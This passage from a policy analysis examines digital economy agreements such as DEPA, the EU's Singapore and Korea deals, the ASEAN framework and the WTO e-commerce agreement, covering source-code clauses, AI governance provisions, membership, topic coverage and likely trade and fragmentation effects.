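Critics think these clauses make it harder to hold AI developers to account. The Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* argues that source code provisions hinder AI regulation and recommends revising or removing them. According to Burri and colleagues, Katherine Tai, then the US trade representative, said in December 2023 that certain digital trade provisions, including those on source code, amounted to "policy suicide". The United States had once promoted such rules, but Li and Tanita report that it withdrew its support for them in the WTO talks.

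The exception for regulators in paragraph 2 is a good answer to this objection when a public authority does the inspecting, because it covers disclosure to a government agency, regulatory body or court. It would probably not cover a law that required AI developers to open their code to independent auditors or university researchers before sale, unless those people worked on a regulator's behalf. Legal doubt can also discourage a government from writing an audit law, even one it might have defended successfully.

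On the other hand, an auditor of AI may need other evidence more than source code. A modern AI system's behaviour depends largely on numerical weights set in training, and reading the code reveals little about them. Article 28 does not define source code. A demand to run the X-ray system on test images probably falls outside the ban, and a demand for its weights or training data may too. The clause may therefore restrict regulators less than the critics fear for many AI systems, although a tribunal could read it more broadly.

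The clause could also widen without a new negotiation. Under paragraph 5, if Australia and Singapore each accept a duty in a later treaty not to demand algorithms expressed in source code, Article 28 will cover those algorithms too. The two duties can come from separate treaties. The drafters therefore planned for this rule to grow stronger as trade law developed, which would limit regulators further. The AI article in the same treaty has no comparable mechanism for strengthening the promise of safe and responsible use.

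### The European Union's exception for AI

The European Union took a different approach in its agreements with Singapore and Korea, which have no dedicated AI article but include AI in the exception to the rules on data flows. Burri and colleagues quote the EU–Singapore version, which lists "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" among the legitimate reasons for restricting transfers, alongside cybersecurity and online safety. The list is open-ended, and both agreements call for an interpretation that takes account of how digital technologies evolve.

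If the EU blocked the transfer of patient data for training an AI system it considered unsafe, it could cite this ground directly, though it would still have to meet the rest of the exception test. Under DEPA, a government would first have to persuade arbitrators that AI safety is a legitimate public policy objective. The difference is modest because the arbitrators would probably agree.

Singapore included an AI article in all five of its other digital economy agreements, so the omission was probably the EU's choice. The EU already has detailed AI legislation. A promise to promote governance frameworks would add little to that, whereas an exception can help the EU defend measures it takes under its own law. A government with no AI law yet may find the cooperation clause more useful, since it offers contact with more experienced regulators.

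## Whether the agreements offer an international template

A treaty works as an international template if other states adopt it, it achieves something the WTO cannot, and it makes a difference in practice. States are taking up the idea of a separate digital treaty faster than they are joining DEPA. The agreements also contain data rules that the WTO has failed to produce. It is much less clear that they have changed anything for companies.

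### Who has signed

Burri and colleagues found in November 2025 that the parties were mostly rich countries. In the first six agreements, every party except Chile and Ukraine had a GDP per person between about $32,000 and $83,000. The African protocol was the one clear exception. Singapore belonged to six of the ten agreements. The European Union signed its first only in 2025, and the United States has not followed up its 2019 agreement with Japan.

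Burri and colleagues consider the EU's arrival important because most earlier parties belonged to the CPTPP, while the EU is stricter about personal data. They conclude that states can cooperate on digital trade without first agreeing on how to govern data. Burri made a similar point about the EFTA states in Swissinfo's *Switzerland among vanguard shaping global digital age* in November 2025. Switzerland had long relied on the WTO for digital rules, and Burri called its role as a rule-maker in this area "fairly recent". The EFTA–Singapore agreement is now in force for some of its parties.

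DEPA has grown slowly. Korea joined in May 2024, and Murillo (2026), in *País se incorpora al Acuerdo de Asociación de Economía Digital*, reported Costa Rica's entry in September 2026, which brought the membership to five. According to *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA)*, an overview from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, eight more governments have applied: China, Canada, Peru, the United Arab Emirates, El Salvador, Ukraine, Uruguay and Thailand. Costa Rica's accession took about three years, much longer than the thirteen months DEPA's founders needed to negotiate the agreement. China and Canada began the process in 2022 and are still waiting.

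China's application to join DEPA would be the hardest test of the model. China would have to accept the agreement's enforceable rule on data transfers, and every existing member would have to agree to the terms of its accession. Applying does not show that a government would accept the rules.

Two other groups of states have meanwhile concluded their own agreements. One is ASEAN, whose members signed a Digital Economy Framework Agreement in Manila on 14 November 2026. Cepeda (2026) reports in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* that it is legally binding and covers data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI. It takes effect 180 days after signing, in mid-May 2027, and replaces the 2019 e-commerce agreement that Burri and colleagues left off their list. They had expected the new agreement to bring in more developing countries. Three ASEAN members, Cambodia, Laos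 and Myanmar, are among the least developed countries.

The EU and Canada concluded talks on a digital trade agreement on 30 October 2026, less than eight months after opening them, according to the European Commission's *EU and Canada conclude negotiations on a digital trade agreement* (2026). The EU still has to check and translate the text before it goes to the Council and the European Parliament. Canada has finished these negotiations while its four-year-old application to join DEPA is still open.

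The two negotiations are also relevant to the argument that digital-only talks are quick. The ASEAN states needed about two years to reach a substantial conclusion and another year to sign. They did not have to negotiate sugar quotas, but their laws and digital infrastructure differ widely. Limiting talks to digital issues seems to speed them up most when the parties already have similar rules.

### Copying DEPA or copying the idea

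Burri and colleagues' comparison table divides DEPA into 27 topics, from paperless trading to digital inclusion. The number of these topics that another agreement covers roughly measures how closely it follows DEPA.

| Agreement | DEPA topics covered, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Korea–Singapore | 24 |
| Australia–Singapore | 23 |
| United Kingdom–Singapore | 22 |
| African Digital Trade Protocol | 22 |
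| United Kingdom–Ukraine | 20 |
| EFTA–Singapore | 20 |
| European Union–Singapore | 15 |
| United States–Japan | 11 |
| CPTPP digital chapter, for comparison | 11 |

Some counts may be one too low. The authors' notes cite an article on small businesses in the US–Japan agreement and one on competition in the African protocol, but the table leaves both boxes blank. The table also excludes the EU–Korea agreement.

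No DEPA member took part in the African protocol, so its score indicates that DEPA's list of subjects has spread beyond Singapore's own treaties, unless African negotiators arrived at much the same list independently. The two European agreements with Singapore suggest that coverage also depends on the partner. Singapore signed both in 2025, but the EU agreement covers five fewer topics than the EFTA one. The EU agreement has no article on AI, digital identities, financial technology or competition, all of which EFTA accepted.

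The EU seems to have its own template. It began with non-binding "digital partnerships" with Singapore, Korea and Canada, then negotiated a binding treaty with each to complement an existing trade agreement. Burri and colleagues describe this as a gradual approach. For the Canadian agreement, the Commission emphasises data flows, electronic contracts and invoices, and consumer protection, which the EU–Singapore agreement also covers.

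The ASEAN agreement is closer to DEPA in the subjects it covers. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, named digital payments, business identities and electronic trade documents as possible first projects, and DEPA has provisions on all three. But the ASEAN agreement lets countries that are ready start a project while others join later. For example, a few members could open up data flows in a single sector. States that join DEPA must accept the whole agreement.

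The best evidence on how new these rules are comes from *Norm Entrepreneurship in Digital Trade*, which divides the digital provisions of 12 selected agreements into 34 issues and codes how binding each provision is, taking account of the exceptions that governments kept. It identifies 14 issues in the newer agreements that the earlier American-led ones did not cover, including digital identities, electronic invoicing and AI governance. Most of the innovation came in DEPA and the Australia–Singapore agreement, and later treaties made minor changes to it.

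The purpose of the rules had also changed. The American-led agreements mainly protected technology companies' access to foreign markets, often through hard law. The newer ones focused more on cooperation between regulators and on making digital systems work together, mostly through soft law. The study calls Singapore a "norm entrepreneur", a state that tries to persuade a critical mass of other states to accept a new standard of behaviour, and finds substantial evidence that Singapore did this deliberately.

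The sample makes the new norms look more widespread than they were. The study included only agreements with substantial digital provisions, which excluded treaties whose negotiators had ignored the norms. Each of the nine newer agreements also has Singapore or the United Kingdom as a party. The study shows convincingly that Singapore's ideas were new and that a small circle of like-minded governments adopted them. The African and ASEAN agreements, both concluded after the study's cut-off, are better evidence that the ideas have spread further.

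### What the WTO text leaves out

Burri told Swissinfo that a clash between the EU, the United States and China had kept the WTO from reaching global rules on digital trade. She said that Europe treats privacy as a fundamental right, the United States champions free speech and has weak privacy protection, and China puts national security first.

About 90 WTO members negotiated an Agreement on Electronic Commerce and finished the text in 2024. The table compares its coverage with that of the ten digital economy agreements, using Burri and colleagues' findings.

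| Subject | Agreement on Electronic Commerce | Digital economy agreements that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Customs duties on electronic transmissions | yes | 10 of 10 |
| Protection of personal data | yes | 10 of 10 |
| Online consumer protection | yes | 10 of 10 |
| Open government data | yes, non-binding | 10 of 10 |
| Paperless trading | yes | 9 of 10 |
| Cross-border data flows | no | 10 of 10 |
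| Data localisation | no | 10 of 10 |
| Source code | no | 9 of 10 |
| AI | no | 7 of 10 |
| Digital identities | no | 7 of 10 |
| Competition in the data economy | no | 7 of 10 |

Burri and colleagues call the WTO text "DEA-minus", meaning that it is narrower and shallower than digital economy agreements (DEAs). It covers 11 of DEPA's 27 topics, the same number as the CPTPP chapter. But the CPTPP has rules on data flows, data localisation and equal treatment of digital products, whereas the WTO text instead covers electronic invoicing, electronic payments and open government data, which governments find much easier to agree on.

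The verdict on depth needs some qualification because, although many duties are weak, others are firm. In the text attached to the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026), for example, each party "shall endeavour" to have a legal framework for electronic transactions. But customs authorities must make their forms available electronically and, with some exceptions, accept them in that form. A party also generally may not deny legal effect to a signature merely because it is electronic. These rules may matter more to a small furniture exporter than a rule on source code.

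Burri and colleagues also credit the WTO text with supporting developing and least developed countries better than digital economy agreements do. It offers these countries transition periods and help building capacity, so that they can both trade digitally and take part in making the rules. The WTO's *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force by mid-2027* describes training courses and assessments of each country's needs.

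Leaving out data flows may also have helped the WTO text win support from members with very different views. China and the EU both support it, whereas no digital economy agreement yet includes more than one of China, the EU and the United States. The agreements have gone further than the WTO on substance, but they have not resolved the conflict that Burri blames for the deadlock.

### Where the WTO agreement stands

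The Agreement on Electronic Commerce is not in force. In February and December 2025, its supporters asked the General Council to add it to the WTO's rules, but they did not get the required consensus. On 28 March 2026 they adopted interim arrangements to apply the agreement among themselves. It will take effect once 45 members have formally accepted it, and the coordinators are aiming for mid-2027. By June, 67 members accounting for about 70% of world trade supported this plan. Switzerland, one of them, opened a public consultation on the agreement in October that runs until 28 January 2027, as Ziegler (2026) notes in *WTO*.

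The United States stayed out of the e-commerce deal, although the first Trump administration had pressed for the talks in 2017, according to Kanth's *MC14* (2026). Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that the United States told the General Council in July 2026 that the deal was not a WTO agreement. Pakistan did not object to the substance, but it and India asked on what basis the participants could use the WTO's director-general and staff without the membership's consent.

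Much like DEPA's founders, the group has gone ahead without waiting for everyone else. Every non-African party to the ten digital economy agreements supports the interim arrangements except the United States and Chile, and Chile has announced that it will join. These governments apparently want the WTO text to set a common minimum and digital economy agreements to cover whatever goes beyond it.

A second failure at the WTO has given more practical value to the agreements' clause against customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded films. WTO members had repeatedly renewed a promise not to charge these duties since 1998, but they could not agree on another extension in March 2026, according to *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026), a paper from the International Institute for Sustainable Development. The office of the US trade representative blamed Brazil and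 Turkey in its *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026). A General Council meeting also ended without a decision on the lapsed promise, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

All ten digital economy agreements permanently ban customs duties on electronic transmissions between their parties. While WTO members' promise not to charge these duties lasted, the ban mostly repeated it. Now that the promise has lapsed, Australia still may not charge duty on a film downloaded from Singapore, whatever happens at the WTO. Ordinary digital trade chapters, including the CPTPP's, contain the same ban, so it is a reason to make digital rules outside the WTO, but not specifically through digital economy agreements.

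### Effects on trade

Burri and colleagues leave open the question of the agreements' "real impact on the ground" and refer readers to two works, neither of which tests what a digital economy agreement adds. The Elms study of the EU–Singapore agreement considered potential effects before the treaty existed. A 2023 report for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum covers the economic impact of digital trade rules, which include those in ordinary trade agreements.

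Larger estimates have the same limitation. Swissinfo cites WTO and Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) estimates that fragmented regulation of data flows would cut global output by 5%, while a balance of openness and rules would add 2%. Removing all regulation would also hold back growth, because people would lose trust. This supports Burri's view that a country can commit to free data flows and still protect its citizens. But the estimates compare ways of regulating data flows worldwide, and do not show how far any treaty moves a country from one to another.

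Trade figures that accompany new agreements can also be misleading. About half of the roughly $23 billion in services trade between the EFTA states and Singapore could have been delivered digitally, according to Singapore's trade ministry. All of that trade took place before the agreement. Trade in goods and services between the EU and Canada grew by 80% from 2016 to 2025, or nearly 7% a year, without a digital economy agreement. At that rate, it would grow by more than a fifth in the first three years of the new agreement, even if the agreement did nothing to increase it.

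A better study would compare pairs of countries that have a digital economy agreement with similar pairs that have only an ordinary digital trade chapter. That would be difficult with so few agreements, especially as Singapore is a party to most of them. Governments may also choose partners with whom digital trade is already growing. Some parties, such as Australia and Singapore, already had the main data rules through the CPTPP, so any additional effect would have to come mainly from the newer subjects, where the duties are mostly soft.

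Burri told Swissinfo that these agreements offer legal certainty rather than lower tariffs or newly opened markets, and that this matters most to small and medium-sized companies, which cannot afford to comply with different rules in every country. Legal certainty is hard to detect in trade statistics because part of its value is that governments refrain from introducing restrictions. A survey could ask companies whether a treaty had influenced their decision to enter a market or their choice of where to store data. Kok Ping Soon, the chief executive of the Singapore Business Federation, proposed judging the ASEAN agreement in a similar way, by whether companies see less paperwork at borders, smoother digital payments and data flows they can trust.

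### Fragmentation and the "copy-adapt" defence

Burri and colleagues also leave open whether the agreements reduce or worsen fragmentation. National laws on data differ, and treaties that limit those differences can help companies. But each new treaty adds its own wording, so a digital economy agreement could bring two countries' laws closer together while making the international rules as a whole more complicated.

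Korea and Singapore are covered by two overlapping texts, since they have a digital agreement with each other and both belong to DEPA. Their own agreement protects source code, while DEPA does not. The two are compatible because Singapore can comply with both by following the stricter one. But a Korean software company has to know which treaty contains the protection it needs. Small companies, which are supposed to gain most from legal certainty, are the least able to pay a lawyer to find out.

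Burri and colleagues defend such differences by describing the drafting as "copy-adapt" rather than "copy-paste", meaning that governments copy a familiar rule and adjust it, including the freedom it leaves them to regulate. The EFTA–Singapore agreement has an exception that they found in no other digital economy agreement. It lets a party take the measures it considers necessary for its essential security to protect critical public infrastructure, such as power grids and water supplies, against deliberate attack. If Singapore made grid operators keep their control data in the country after a cyberattack, it could cite this exception against Norway. Against New Zealand it would have to rely on DEPA's more general security exception, which would probably lead to the same result, so an adaptation of this kind makes the treaties longer but not harder to comply with.

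The defence is weaker where a difference in exceptions changes which restrictions are lawful. Two treaties with the same rule on data flows can then permit different laws. The clearest case is the African protocol, which has no general exception.

Singapore's central role may limit fragmentation. It is a party to seven of the twelve agreements concluded so far, counting the ASEAN and EU–Canada ones, and it would struggle to run a separate version of its data law for each partner. It is likely to write one law that satisfies all seven, so companies from every partner country would face the same rules in Singapore. This would not bring the EU's rules closer to those of China or the United States, and Burri and colleagues expect the WTO agreement to do little about fragmentation either. To find out whether digital economy agreements reduce fragmentation, researchers would have to compare the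 parties' national laws before and after signing with those of similar countries that did not sign.
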